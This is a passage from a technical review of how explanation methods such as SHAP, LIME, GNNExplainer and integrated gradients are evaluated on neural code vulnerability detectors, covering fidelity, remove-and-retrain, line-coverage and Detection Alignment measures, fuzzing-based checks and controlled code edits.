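The two detectors give different outputs on the repaired version. The crude detector still outputs 0.9, and its Shapley values assign the whole 0.8 to `strcpy`. The better one outputs 0.1, with Shapley values of 0.4 for `strcpy` and −0.4 for the check. The best way to handle missing tokens is therefore to explain the predictions for both the vulnerable and repaired versions. A developer responding to a new alarm has no repaired version to compare, but can insert a plausible check and measure how much the output drops. This test needs a control, because the detector may respond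 to any extra `if`. A useless check such as `if (strlen(name) >= 5000) return;` looks similar but leaves the sixteen-character buffer unprotected. If it lowers the output as much as the real check does, the detector isn't relating the length to the size of the buffer.

Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, describe a real case from the XML library libxml2, CVE-2016-1834. A function counts the characters of a string in an integer variable, which overflows if the string is long enough and turns negative. The calling function uses this length to reserve memory, reserves too little, and then copies past the end with `memcpy`. The repair adds two lines that stop the function if the length is negative. ReVeal, the graph detector from Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, flagged the vulnerable version, and three explanation methods highlighted different lines in it:

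- GNNExplainer highlighted the line that reserves the memory.
- GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer, highlighted the line that stores the length and a line after the copy.
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, highlighted the line that increments the counter and the line that returns it.

Several of these lines would help a developer find the missing check, but they don't establish that ReVeal responded to it. A detector that had only learned to flag `memcpy` next to a memory allocation could produce similar highlights.

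### Altered code that the detector never learned from

Deleting `strcpy` from `greet` leaves the statement `(buf, name);`. This is legal C that evaluates two names and discards the results, but hardly any programmer would write it. Deleting a bracket instead leaves code that doesn't compile. The detector returns a probability in both cases, although its training never constrained that probability.

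Two detectors could make the same predictions on every real function and still get different deletion scores because their predictions differ on broken code. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that the quality rating of an explanation for a realistic input should not change when only the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes. They are partly concerned about deception. LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, so a company could build a model that relies on a person's race in real cases but ignores it on the artificial ones. The explanation would then make a biased model look fair.

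One remedy is to retrain the detector so that altered code is no longer unfamiliar. Researchers call this remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, and it has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens in every training and test example with the method under examination.
2. Remove the top tenth, say, from each example and put a neutral marker in their place.
3. Train a new detector on the stripped training examples and measure its accuracy on the stripped test examples.
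4. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two losses of accuracy.

If the highest-ranked tokens are the informative ones, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random tokens does. The new detector was trained on code with gaps, so the gaps alone no longer explain a drop.

But the detector trained after the tokens are removed is a different network from the one that needs explaining. If a function contains two interchangeable warning signs and the ranking removes only the one that the original detector used, the new detector can learn the other and lose no accuracy. The ranking then looks worthless, even though it was right about the original detector. Remove-and-retrain measures how much the removed tokens help with the task when the rest of the code is still available, and a detector may well ignore tokens that would help.

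The gaps can also reveal the label. An explanation method may tend to remove library calls from functions that the detector considers vulnerable, and ordinary declarations from the rest. A detector fine-tuned on the stripped code could learn to recognize vulnerable functions by what is missing. Its accuracy would stay high, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the ranking had missed the important tokens. The risk is greatest if they strip only the vulnerable examples, because any gap then marks a function as vulnerable. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result for vulnerability detectors. Researchers could check for the problem by training a small classifier on only the positions of the gaps. If it predicts the label better than chance, the gaps reveal the label and the test is unreliable.

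Rawal and colleagues propose a different remedy, AXE, which avoids artificial inputs by judging an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's outputs across real data. They designed it for tables, where a column such as blood pressure means the same thing in every row. Code has no such columns, so the twelfth token of one function has no counterpart in another. A token can also predict an output without influencing it. The opening bracket after `strcpy` is present whenever the call is, so it predicts the toy detectors' behaviour about as well as `strcpy` does, even though neither detector uses it.

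### Judging a ranking with the model that produced it

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the true ranking of the tokens. Researchers usually fall back on fidelity, which measures how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. For detectors that read token sequences, the usual procedure is to alter the k highest-ranked tokens in each of T examples and average the drop in the output:

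fidelity = (1/T) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)]

where xᵢ* is example i after the alteration. Ganz and colleagues object that this uses the model twice, first to find the relevant code and then to judge whether the finding was right. For single deletion with k = 1, the circle is complete. The method picks the token whose deletion causes the largest drop, and the measure rewards the largest drop, so no other method can ever do better.

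A small change to the second toy detector shows how misleading this can be. Let a comma add 0.05 to the probability, so that the full code gets 0.95:

f = 0.1 + 0.8·(a + b − a·b) + 0.05·comma

An explanation that ranks the comma first has a one-token fidelity of 0.05. One that ranks `strcpy` first has a fidelity of zero, because `16` is enough to sustain the prediction when `strcpy` is removed. If the test removes two tokens, however, ranking `strcpy` and `16` first gives a fidelity of 0.8, while ranking the comma and either of them first gives 0.05. The best-scoring explanation therefore depends on k, the number of tokens removed, and nothing about the detector determines which k is right.

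Fidelity is an easy test, but it still rules out rankings that do no better than chance. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods with a random choice of tokens. On SySeVR, altering seven random tokens lowered the average probability by 0.13 on test programs from SARD. Altering LIME's top seven lowered it by 0.86, and altering DeepLift's top seven lowered it by 0.42, the smallest drop among the five methods. The tokens these methods rank highest therefore affect the output, but they may not do so by the route the detector follows on intact code.

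The scores also depend heavily on the data. On Big-Vul, LIME's top seven tokens lowered SySeVR's output by only 0.22. Another measure, for graph detectors, keeps the top-ranked nodes, blanks the others and gives a high score if the output hardly changes. Random nodes also scored well on this measure on Big-Vul, as any selection would if the detector's output barely responds to the blanking.

### Fidelity compared with the lines that contain the flaw

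Cheng and colleagues tested whether explanations with high fidelity also have good localization, meaning that the highlighted code matches the lines that contain the flaw. They applied five explanation methods, including GNNExplainer and GradCAM, to four graph detectors, and five methods, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, to three detectors that read sequences. Both groups include a version of DeepLift, which passes relevance back through the layers relative to a reference input. They tested only vulnerable code that the detectors had classified correctly.

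To measure localization, they used line coverage:

LC = |highlighted tokens or nodes ∩ those in the labeled lines| / |those in the labeled lines|

They calculated it separately for the lines that trigger the flaw and the lines that a repair changes. In the vulnerable `greet`, the `strcpy` line triggers the flaw. In one of the study's SARD programs, a `memmove` triggers the flaw by reading more characters than its source buffer holds, but the repair changes the lines that create and fill that buffer.

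For GNNExplainer applied to IVDetect on SARD, fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, coverage of the triggering lines from 7% to 64%, and coverage of the repair lines from 18% to 66%. The ranges are probably wide because the explanations varied from one to seven nodes. Even a well-chosen node cannot cover a flaw that spans several lines. In a smaller run with the same detector and method, fidelity fell from 90% to 57% as the explanation grew from one node to seven, while coverage of the triggering lines rose from 3% to 68%. The contrast between 92% fidelity and 7% coverage therefore overstates GNNExplainer's failure to identify the triggering lines.

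Comparing coverage with chance and with a perfect list is more informative. On the SARD programs, SHAP's top seven tokens covered 28% of the tokens in the repair lines for VulDeePecker. Seven random tokens covered 18%, and a perfect list of seven could have covered 83%. For TokenLSTM, a recurrent network that reads whole functions, the figures were 23%, 11% and 85%. Results for the graph methods were inconsistent. GradCAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines for one detector, while the other four methods did worse than random nodes in most cases. Methods with the highest fidelity often had poor coverage.

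ReVeal correctly flagged a vulnerable function in the network tool tcpdump and another in the download tool curl, but none of the five graph methods highlighted the line a developer would need to repair in either function. In curl, the repair changes `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. That follows if the explanations are meant to locate flaws. If they are meant to describe the detector, a low coverage score is ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong about the detector or may correctly show that the detector relies on something irrelevant.

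To try to separate the two possibilities, they retrained ReVeal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from SARD. The functions in each pair had the same number of lines, which kept other differences small. They compared the old and new detectors on two weakness types for which accuracy was similar. For TokenLSTM, SHAP's coverage of the repair lines rose from 21% to 34% with seven tokens. For ReVeal, GradCAM's coverage rose from 40% to 68%. Coverage rose for most of the methods that use the network's internals or fit a surrogate, so the detectors and their training data were partly responsible for the earlier failure.

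Fidelity fell at the same time, from 64% to 52% for SHAP and from 45% to 21% for GradCAM. One plausible reason is that blanking a line doesn't repair it. If the flaw is a 50-character buffer that should hold 100, removing the number leaves the buffer without a stated size, and training on pairs gives a detector no particular reason to classify that function as safe.

The researchers also blanked whole lines. In the retrained TokenLSTM, blanking the repair lines lowered the probability by 0.59 on average, and blanking the triggering lines lowered it by 0.11. This makes sense for a classifier, because the triggering line also appears in safe code and so does little to separate the classes. A detector can therefore do what its training rewards while giving low weight to the statement that performs the overflow.

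Another measure from the study, the vulnerability unrelated ratio, covers random alterations of one to three tokens or nodes that reverse a correct verdict. It is the share of these alterations that touch neither the triggering lines nor the repair lines. Across the seven detectors, it ranged from 43% to 90%. Irrelevant changes can therefore reverse a verdict, but the figures lack a baseline. If the labeled lines hold a tenth of the tokens, three tokens chosen at random will miss them all about 73% of the time. A ratio near 73% would then arise even if the detector were no more sensitive to irrelevant tokens than to relevant ones.

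The strongest evidence about the detectors comes from new repairs. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly detected vulnerable examples from each SARD subset and repaired them by hand, differently from the dataset's own repairs. In the `memmove` program, the dataset's repair enlarges the source buffer. The hand-made repairs either shrank the destination buffer, which also limits the amount copied, or limited the copy to 50 characters. All of these repairs remove the flaw. The researchers used only tokens that already occurred in SARD, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the results.

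The detectors recognized 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired examples as safe. IVDetect did best and DeepWuKong, which classifies graphs of related statements, did worst. Accuracy on SARD's own repairs was 55 to 87 percentage points higher. Those repairs mostly follow fixed patterns, which the detectors had evidently learned better than the condition that makes a copy safe. Even the numbering of placeholder names affected DeepWuKong's predictions. After the researchers changed the order of the variables in one pair of programs, it misclassified both the vulnerable and the repaired version.

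The token `100` in the source buffer's declaration may cause a verdict of "safe" and get a large score as a result. The hand-made repairs indicate that, for most examples, the detector does not compare the two buffers, even though a reader might infer from the score that it does.

### Program crashes as independent evidence

Ganz and colleagues looked for evidence independent of the detector. They used a directed fuzzer, a program that runs software on many generated inputs to make it crash, steering those inputs towards chosen lines. They aimed the fuzzer for an hour at the ten lines that an explanation method ranked highest in each vulnerable function, then replayed each crash in a debugger. They call the exact location of a crash "local ground truth".

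They applied this to known vulnerable versions of libxml2, Libming and Giflib, three libraries the detectors had not seen in training. They compared the highlighted lines with the crashes on three measures: how many crashes the fuzzer found for each path through the program, how many highlighted lines ran before a crash, and how long the program took to go from a highlighted line to the crash.

GNNExplainer did best on the second measure, with an average of 15.48% of its highlighted lines running before the crash, compared with 8.21% for random lines from the same functions. SmoothGrad's lines were the closest to the crash, at 0.077 seconds compared with 0.124 for random lines. So the explanations contain information about where programs fail, but even for GNNExplainer, most of the highlighted lines played no part in the crash.

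The fuzzer also reproduced seven known vulnerabilities faster when its targets were the lines SmoothGrad selected for the Devign detector. One took 15 minutes instead of 39, and another took three and a half hours when an undirected fuzzer hadn't found it in 24 hours. These results make the explanation method look somewhat better than it is, because the timing test did not include random lines from the vulnerable function, which would also have directed the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

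Measures based on deletion gave different results. The built-in explanations of LineVul, a transformer detector, scored up to 400% better on deletion than the separate explanation methods, but only 9.97% of the lines they highlighted ran before a crash. In the libxml2 example, removing the two lines SmoothGrad highlighted reversed ReVeal's prediction, although one of them only returns the length. Removing the line GNNExplainer highlighted, which allocates too little memory, left the prediction unchanged. Ganz and colleagues consider this a failure of the deletion test, because the test favours the less relevant lines.

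If the goal is to find causes, the example can be read the other way. ReVeal's prediction changed when the two lines were removed but not when the faulty allocation was removed. Although the altered code is unusual, this is evidence about what ReVeal used. The fuzzer can't provide such evidence because it tests lines without running the detector. A crash can show whether an explanation points near the flaw, but not whether the detector relied on that code. Rawal and colleagues make a similar point about every test with a fixed correct answer, which gives the same highlights the same score even if two models relied on different features.

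Crash sites are an imperfect guide even to flaws. In libxml2, the integer overflows in one function and the program crashes in another, so a measure of distance to the crash favours code near the crash over the code that caused it. The method also can't test lines that the fuzzer never reaches, or flaws that leak data without a crash.

The ranking of the methods even reverses when the measure changes. GradCAM came closest to the triggering lines in Cheng and colleagues' SARD tests, where GNNExplainer was usually worse than chance. When Ganz and colleagues scored methods by the lines run before a crash, GNNExplainer did best and GradCAM did worst. The two studies used different programs and explanations of different lengths, so neither refutes the other, but a developer can't assume that a method that did well in one setting will do well in another.

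### Why explanation methods disagree

The libxml2 function is one example of a general pattern in which explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Rawal and colleagues use four methods to explain a single prediction from a network that predicts diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counts it as evidence for diabetes. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

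Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that many of these methods disagree because they calculate different quantities. The methods differ in what they count as an absent feature, which reference input they start from, which path they follow from it, which altered inputs they sample, and how they pass relevance back through the layers. If so, asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question. The toy detector that needs both tokens supports their argument. A token's deletion score of 0.8 correctly measures how much the output drops when that token is removed, and its Shapley value of 0.4 is its correct share of the total when credit is averaged over all orders of adding the tokens.

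The reply explains the disagreement without settling which ranking to use. Whether removing one token would reverse a verdict has a single answer, so someone who wants to know it should test it directly instead of choosing between methods. The reply also doesn't apply to disagreement between two runs of the same method, which comes from sampling too few altered inputs. And even a method that calculates its chosen quantity perfectly may reveal little about the network's internal steps.

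Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses their scores to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The result holds for moderately rich model classes, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

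This can happen even in a model with a single numerical input, where completeness requires the input's score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Two such models can have the same outputs at x and the baseline x′ but slope in opposite directions near x. The input then gets the same score in both models, although increasing it slightly raises one model's output and lowers the other's, so the score alone can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

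The theorem doesn't cover single deletion, which isn't complete, and it doesn't imply that scores are uninformative for every model or every question. It also doesn't rule out learning what a slight increase in an input does by making that increase and running the model again. The equivalent experiment for a vulnerability detector is to state the suspected rule, such as "this detector compares the copy length with the buffer size", and test it with realistic pairs of functions that would get different verdicts only if the rule were true.

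## Which code tokens detectors rank highest

Explanation studies disagree about which individual tokens matter most to vulnerability detectors, but they more consistently find that the lines labeled as vulnerable rarely rank high. Several researchers have concluded from this that detectors rely on the wrong evidence. That conclusion depends on how good the labels are and on how well an uninformative ranking would have scored.

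### Early studies of single predictions

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) applied six explanation methods to their own version of VulDeePecker: plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. They noticed many semicolons, brackets and equality signs among the highlighted tokens. They thought this was a sign of overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to other code.

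The paper gives no counts, and these tokens are common in any C program. It prints one complete gadget, from a program that copies 100 wide characters into a buffer with room for 50. Of the gadget's 50 tokens, 21 are semicolons, brackets or equality signs, so ten tokens chosen at random would include about four of them. A top ten with four such tokens would not show whether the detector had overfitted.

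The same gadget provides better evidence against the detector, because the network can't distinguish the sizes 50 and 100. VulDeePecker reads at most 50 tokens, and truncating the gadget to that length removes everything from the destination buffer's declaration except its size. Preprocessing also replaces numbers with placeholders, and in the printed gadget the numbering restarts on each line, so both sizes become `INT0`. Enlarging the destination buffer to 100 characters would fix the program but leave the network's input unchanged. A high score for `INT0` therefore can't mean that the network compared the two sizes, although a reader who sees the original code next to the scores could easily think so.

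The methods also disagreed about this gadget. Integrated gradients highlighted `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer, while LIME highlighted `memmove`, which causes the overflow, and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME's answer looks better to a security reviewer, but across the whole dataset, the output dropped by about the same amount when Warnecke and colleagues removed the top tokens from either method.

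Across the VulDeePecker data, all six methods produced different top tens. Some of this variation is sampling noise, because LIME, SHAP and LEMNA alter tokens at random. Repeated runs of any one of these three methods on the same gadgets produced top tens that overlapped by 42% to 45% on average. Two random top tens from a 50-token gadget would overlap by 20% on average.

Chakraborty and colleagues examined token-based and graph-based detectors and showed one example of each. They used LEMNA for the token-based detector and node activation, which measures how strongly the network responds at each node, for the graph-based one. Activation is a weak substitute for an importance score because an active node may have no effect on later layers.

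In the token-based example, the detector correctly flagged a function that writes text into a buffer with `sprintf`, but the highest-scoring lines were the end of the function's signature and the start of a `switch` statement. The paper calls these lines unrelated to the flaw. In the graph-based example, a function from FFmpeg, the highest-scoring lines also did not include the flawed line, but the paper treats them as good evidence because they share the variables `pb` and `st` with that line.

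By that standard, the signature line in the `sprintf` example is good evidence too. It declares `buf`, the buffer that all three `sprintf` calls write to, without giving its size. The function's label is also doubtful, because static analysis tools labeled the dataset, and Chakraborty and colleagues themselves warn that such tools raise many false alarms. The longest text the function writes needs 12 bytes, so the buffer overflows only if the caller supplies one smaller than that. Two examples with different explainers and standards can't establish that graph detectors use better evidence.

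A ranking may also apply only to one training run. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained nine detectors on Devign three times each, changing only the random seed. On average, different runs of the same detector gave different labels to 34.9% of the test functions. The proportion was 23% for Code2Vec, the most stable detector, and 50% for ReVeal. The average standard deviation of the F1 scores was only 2.9 points, so the runs were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

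An importance score for an unstable function explains a prediction that another run would have reversed. The detectors also misclassified 47% of unstable functions, compared with 19% of stable ones. All nine detectors agreed on only 7% of the test functions, but this figure exaggerates their differences because Steenhoek and colleagues compared only stable functions, and ReVeal's unstable predictions alone excluded half of the test set. To learn which tokens a type of detector generally relies on, researchers should compute importance scores for several trained copies and look for tokens that rank high in all of them.

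### Measuring the overlap with vulnerable lines

Most of the early work depended on a person looking at highlighted code. Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio extended this kind of inspection from single examples to whole datasets in 2022, but according to Pintore and colleagues, an expert still had to judge the results. Pintore and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no expert, Detection Alignment (DA). It starts from the line scores described earlier, which are sums of token scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and compares them with the labeled lines:

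DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the score of line l, and gₗ is 1 if the line has a vulnerability label and 0 if it doesn't. DA is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. In the fuzzy version, a line with a score of 0.4 belongs to the set of highlighted lines to a degree of 0.4. DA is 1 if the labeled lines all score 1 and the others all score 0.

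Consider three lines of C:

```c
int a[10];
for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The array has positions 0 to 9, but the loop also writes to position 10. Suppose an explanation gives the declaration a score of 0.8, the loop line 1.0 and the write 0.4. If the loop line has the label, DA is 1.0 / (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4), or 0.45.

A developer could repair this flaw in any of the three lines, and if the label marks the line that the repair changed, DA depends on the developer's choice:

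| Repair | Labeled line | DA |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the array to 11 | Declaration | 0.33 |
| Change `<=` to `<` | Loop | 0.45 |
| Write only `if (i < 10)` | Write | 0.14 |

Every row has the same detector, explanation and flaw. A reviewer needs all three lines to recognize the overflow, and labeling all three would raise DA to 0.73.

### Results for transformer detectors

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on each of three datasets. They tested all of them on Big-Vul, because it has line labels. One of the nine combinations, LineVul trained on PrimeVul, had an F1 score below 0.01, and they left it out. The results for the others are:

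| Trained on | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
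| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

DA never exceeds 0.14, even for detectors with an F1 above 0.9, and it is low with every explainer. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the correct predictions.

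The earlier doubt about the paper's printed formula can also be resolved from the attention columns. If the experiments had summed the weights each token gives out, the values for the first and last layers would be identical. They differ, so the experiments evidently summed the weights each token receives.

The paper doesn't report what random line scores would achieve. If one line in ten has a label and the scores are random with an average of 0.5, DA is about 0.09. With one labeled line in five, it is about 0.17. Without knowing the share of labeled lines in the test functions, readers can't tell whether a DA of 0.12 is better or worse than chance.

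DA can also be low when the ranking is right. Suppose the only labeled line in a 30-line function scores 1.0 and the other 29 average 0.2. The labeled line is far ahead of the rest, but DA is 1/6.8, or 0.15, because the small scores add up in the denominator. In one of the paper's examples, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged a function named `path_name`, which has one labeled line. The numerator was 0.35 and the denominator 8.39, so DA was 0.04. Even if the labeled line had received the maximum score and all others had stayed the same, DA would have been only 0.12.

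Some labeled lines may never have reached the detectors. The transformers read at most 510 tokens of code, so the ends of 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were cut off. A flaw in the missing part can't receive a score, which worsens the detector's average.

DA also depends on how readily a detector flags functions, as well as how well it locates flaws, because a vulnerable function that the detector misses scores zero. A detector that flags every function avoids these zeros. CodeT5 trained on Devign has the highest DA in the table, 0.138, but its F1 of 0.10 is about what it would get by flagging every function in the test set. Its high DA therefore doesn't show that training on Devign teaches detectors to find the right lines.

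The PrimeVul values are harder to explain. To reach an F1 of 0.17, CodeBERT must have found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. Even if the functions it missed all count as zero, an average DA of 0.00004 with first-layer attention means that those it found averaged about 0.0005 or less. That is about 200 times lower than for the same architecture trained on the other datasets. Missed functions alone can't explain this gap, so a problem in the calculation or a different way of computing F1 seems more likely than a real difference in what the network uses.

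### Language models with examples in the prompt

In *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Hannan (2026) studied the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. For each function, a retrieval system added the most similar labeled examples to the prompt, and the model answered whether the function was vulnerable. Hannan then applied integrated gradients to every token in the prompt, including those in the examples, and examined the 50 with the highest scores.

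The tests covered vulnerable Python and JavaScript/TypeScript code from four collections. For three of them, Hannan compared the vulnerable and repaired versions character by character and marked the differing tokens as vulnerable. The fourth collection, NodeMedic, included an analysis tool's records of where untrusted input reaches a dangerous function call.

When the model correctly answered yes, about 1% or less of the top 50 tokens were vulnerable ones, and roughly half came from the retrieved examples. Hannan concludes that the model's attributions aren't reliably grounded in the vulnerable code, even when its answers are right. The numbers look different next to the share of the prompt that each group of tokens occupies:

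| Dataset | Vulnerable tokens in prompt | Vulnerable tokens in top 50 | Example tokens in prompt | Example tokens in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul Python | 1.0% | 0.9% | 77% | 48% |
| SVEN Python | 1.0% | 0.5% | 75% | 48% |
| PyVul JavaScript/TypeScript | 1.4% | 0.6% | 82% | 53% |
| NodeMedic | 2.3% | 1.2% | 71% | 44% |

The retrieved examples fill about three quarters of the prompt but only half of the top 50, so they score lower than their length would predict. The other half must come from the code under analysis or from about 120 tokens of other prompt text, such as the instructions. The prompt shares are approximate because they are based on average lengths across all vulnerable functions, including those the model got wrong.

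The vulnerable tokens rank no better than chance either, which supports Hannan's main conclusion. A random token would on average be halfway down a prompt's full ranking. The average vulnerable token was 35% to 49% of the way down when the model answered correctly, and 55% to 60% for the functions it missed. Hannan sees a weak signal in this difference. But the scores measure support for the answer the model gave, which for a missed function is "no", so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

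The result is slightly better when only tokens in the function under analysis are ranked. Vulnerable tokens then made up 8% to 16% of the top 50, compared with 6% to 11% of all the function's tokens. Their share of the top 50 was higher than their share of the function in three collections and lower in the JavaScript and TypeScript collection, which had only 11 correct answers. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because the top 50 includes every token of a function that has fewer than 50.

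Hannan analyzed token scores for only one of the thesis's three models. That model was right in about 60% of cases on the two PyVul collections, where guessing would be right in 50%. At that accuracy, some of the correct classifications must be luck, and there is no reason to expect the vulnerable tokens to score high in those cases. A fairer test would use functions for which the model classifies both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly.

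### Evidence outside the labeled lines

Code labeled as vulnerable does not stand out when measured by attention, AttnLRP or integrated gradients, either in fine-tuned detectors or in a prompted model. This is the most consistent finding across explainers, while the ranking of individual tokens changes with the method. But most of these results use labels derived from repairs, so labeling errors could affect all the explainers in the same way.

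Some repairs only add code, so comparing the two versions gives no line to label in the vulnerable one. The repair of `greet`, for example, adds a length check and changes no existing line, so its DA is zero whatever the explanation highlights. Other repairs include changes unrelated to the flaw. If the test functions resemble those in the manual check of Big-Vul mentioned earlier, about three quarters of them contain no flaw for the labeled lines to mark.

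Vulnerable tokens made up the largest share of the model's top 50 within the function on NodeMedic, whose labels don't come from repairs. The better labels may have helped, but NodeMedic also differs from the other collections in its programs and types of flaw, so one result isn't enough to tell whether they did.

Even a correct label marks only part of what a reviewer would use. A declaration gives a buffer's size, a loop bound determines how far a program writes, and a check may show which values can reach a copy. A detector that highlights these lines may be using good evidence, even if the label leaves them out. A detector can also get a perfect DA for a bad reason. The toy detector from the previous section gives its entire score to `strcpy`, so its DA is 1 when that line is labeled, but it also flags the repaired function.

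For this reason, rewarding high DA during training, as Pintore and colleagues suggest for future work, would be risky. A detector could learn to give high scores to whatever lines developers happened to edit, without learning when those lines are dangerous.

Making small edits to a highlighted line is a better test than measuring its distance from a label. In the array example, changing the declaration from `a[10]` to `a[11]` removes the overflow, while changing it to `a[9]` makes it worse. Both edits change one number, and the code still compiles. If the detector compares the array's size with the loop bound, only the change to 11 should lower its output substantially. If both edits have the same effect, or none, the detector probably isn't making that comparison, even if the declaration scores high.

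The detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested still flagged most of the hand-repaired programs. This kind of evidence needs no line labels, and it supports the critics for those detectors. The transformers in the DA study haven't been tested this way. Their F1 scores fell from as high as 0.93 to between 0.10 and 0.13 when the training data came from Devign instead of Big-Vul. Pintore and colleagues take this drop as further support for their conclusion, but Devign's many wrong labels could have caused much of it, and the scores don't show which tokens were responsible.

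In the `path_name` example, the labeled line calls `strcpy`, but CodeBERT's first-layer attention favored five other lines, including pointer arithmetic and a call to `memcpy`. A reviewer would read those lines too, because pointer arithmetic determines where a copy lands and `memcpy` can also overflow a buffer. Pintore and colleagues suspect that the detector learned a spurious association from Devign, where they counted `memcpy` in 766 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. They give no counts for Devign's safe functions, so the question remains open. If `memcpy` is just as common there, its presence alone can't help a detector tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

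## How training data teach detectors to rely on such tokens

Training rewards a detector only for matching the labels, so a token is useful whenever it is more common in one class than in the other. One can calculate the token's weight from counts in the training data.

### What a harmless name is worth

Suppose a training set has 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 benign functions, and the variable name `ctx_priv` appears in 30% of the vulnerable ones and 5% of the benign ones. Perhaps a project with many reported flaws happens to use that name. Its likelihood ratio is:

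LR = P(name | vulnerable) / P(name | benign) = 0.30 / 0.05 = 6

By Bayes' rule, the presence of the name multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by 6, provided the name is independent of the other evidence within each class. If the rest of a function suggests a probability of 0.30, the odds are 0.43 to 1. The name raises them to 2.57 to 1, a probability of 0.72, and changes the verdict from safe to vulnerable. If the name is absent, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and the probability falls to 0.24.

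Training arrives at nearly the same numbers without any knowledge of Bayes' rule. The name appears in 350 functions, of which 300 are vulnerable. A network that starts by giving every function a probability of 0.5 predicts a total of 175 vulnerable functions among them. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the name's weight w is the predicted total minus the actual one:

∂Loss/∂w = Σ (ŷ − y) = 175 − 300 = −125

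The sum runs over the functions that contain the name. Because the gradient is negative, training raises w until the predicted total reaches 300. In a network whose only input is this name, training ends with w at 2.10 and the constant at −0.31, which gives a probability of 0.86 when the name is present and 0.42 when it is absent.

The same calculation would apply to a missing length check. If other tokens already bring the predicted total to 300, the name gets no weight, so a harmless name helps the network only where its other evidence falls short. It often does, because recognizing an overflow may require comparing two sizes in distant statements, while a name is easy to detect. A detector that used `ctx_priv` alone would classify 62.5% of this training set correctly. In a new project where the name is equally common in both classes, its true likelihood ratio is 1, but the detector would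 still treat it as evidence of a vulnerability.

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case with real counts. LineVul correctly flagged a function from PHP's engine that converts a value to a floating-point number without checking its type. But its attention was highest on a line that sets up a harmless 3-by-3 matrix, especially on the tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}`. These tokens occur together in 198 vulnerable training functions and 67 benign ones. That ratio of about 3 understates their value as evidence, because the dataset has 13 times as many benign functions as vulnerable ones. If the training set has the same balance, the tokens are about 39 times as likely to appear together in a vulnerable function as in a benign one.

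LineVul classified the function as not vulnerable after the researchers changed its layout and rewrote its numbers. The edit split up `{{`, but it also changed several other tokens and wrote zero as `0o0`, which standard C did not allow at the time. So the changed prediction doesn't show that the matrix tokens caused the original one.

### Edits that keep or remove the flaw

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, used more controlled edits. Their framework, VIPer, makes feature-preserving perturbations, which change the code but leave the flaw in place, and feature-eliminating perturbations, which remove the flaw. A good detector should still flag the code after the first kind of edit but not after the second.

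One SARD program reserves 10 bytes and then copies ten integers into them, which takes 40 bytes on most machines. VIPer preserves the flaw by reserving one byte less or copying one byte more, and eliminates it by making the two sizes equal. It finds suitable programs by converting the code to a graph and applying rules, such as one that looks for a buffer smaller than the number of bytes written to it. The rules cover ten types of flaw. Das and colleagues tested five detectors trained on SARD.

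On average, preserving edits changed the verdict in only about 2% of cases, but eliminating edits failed to change it in about 84%. The results for two types of flaw show how much the detectors differ:

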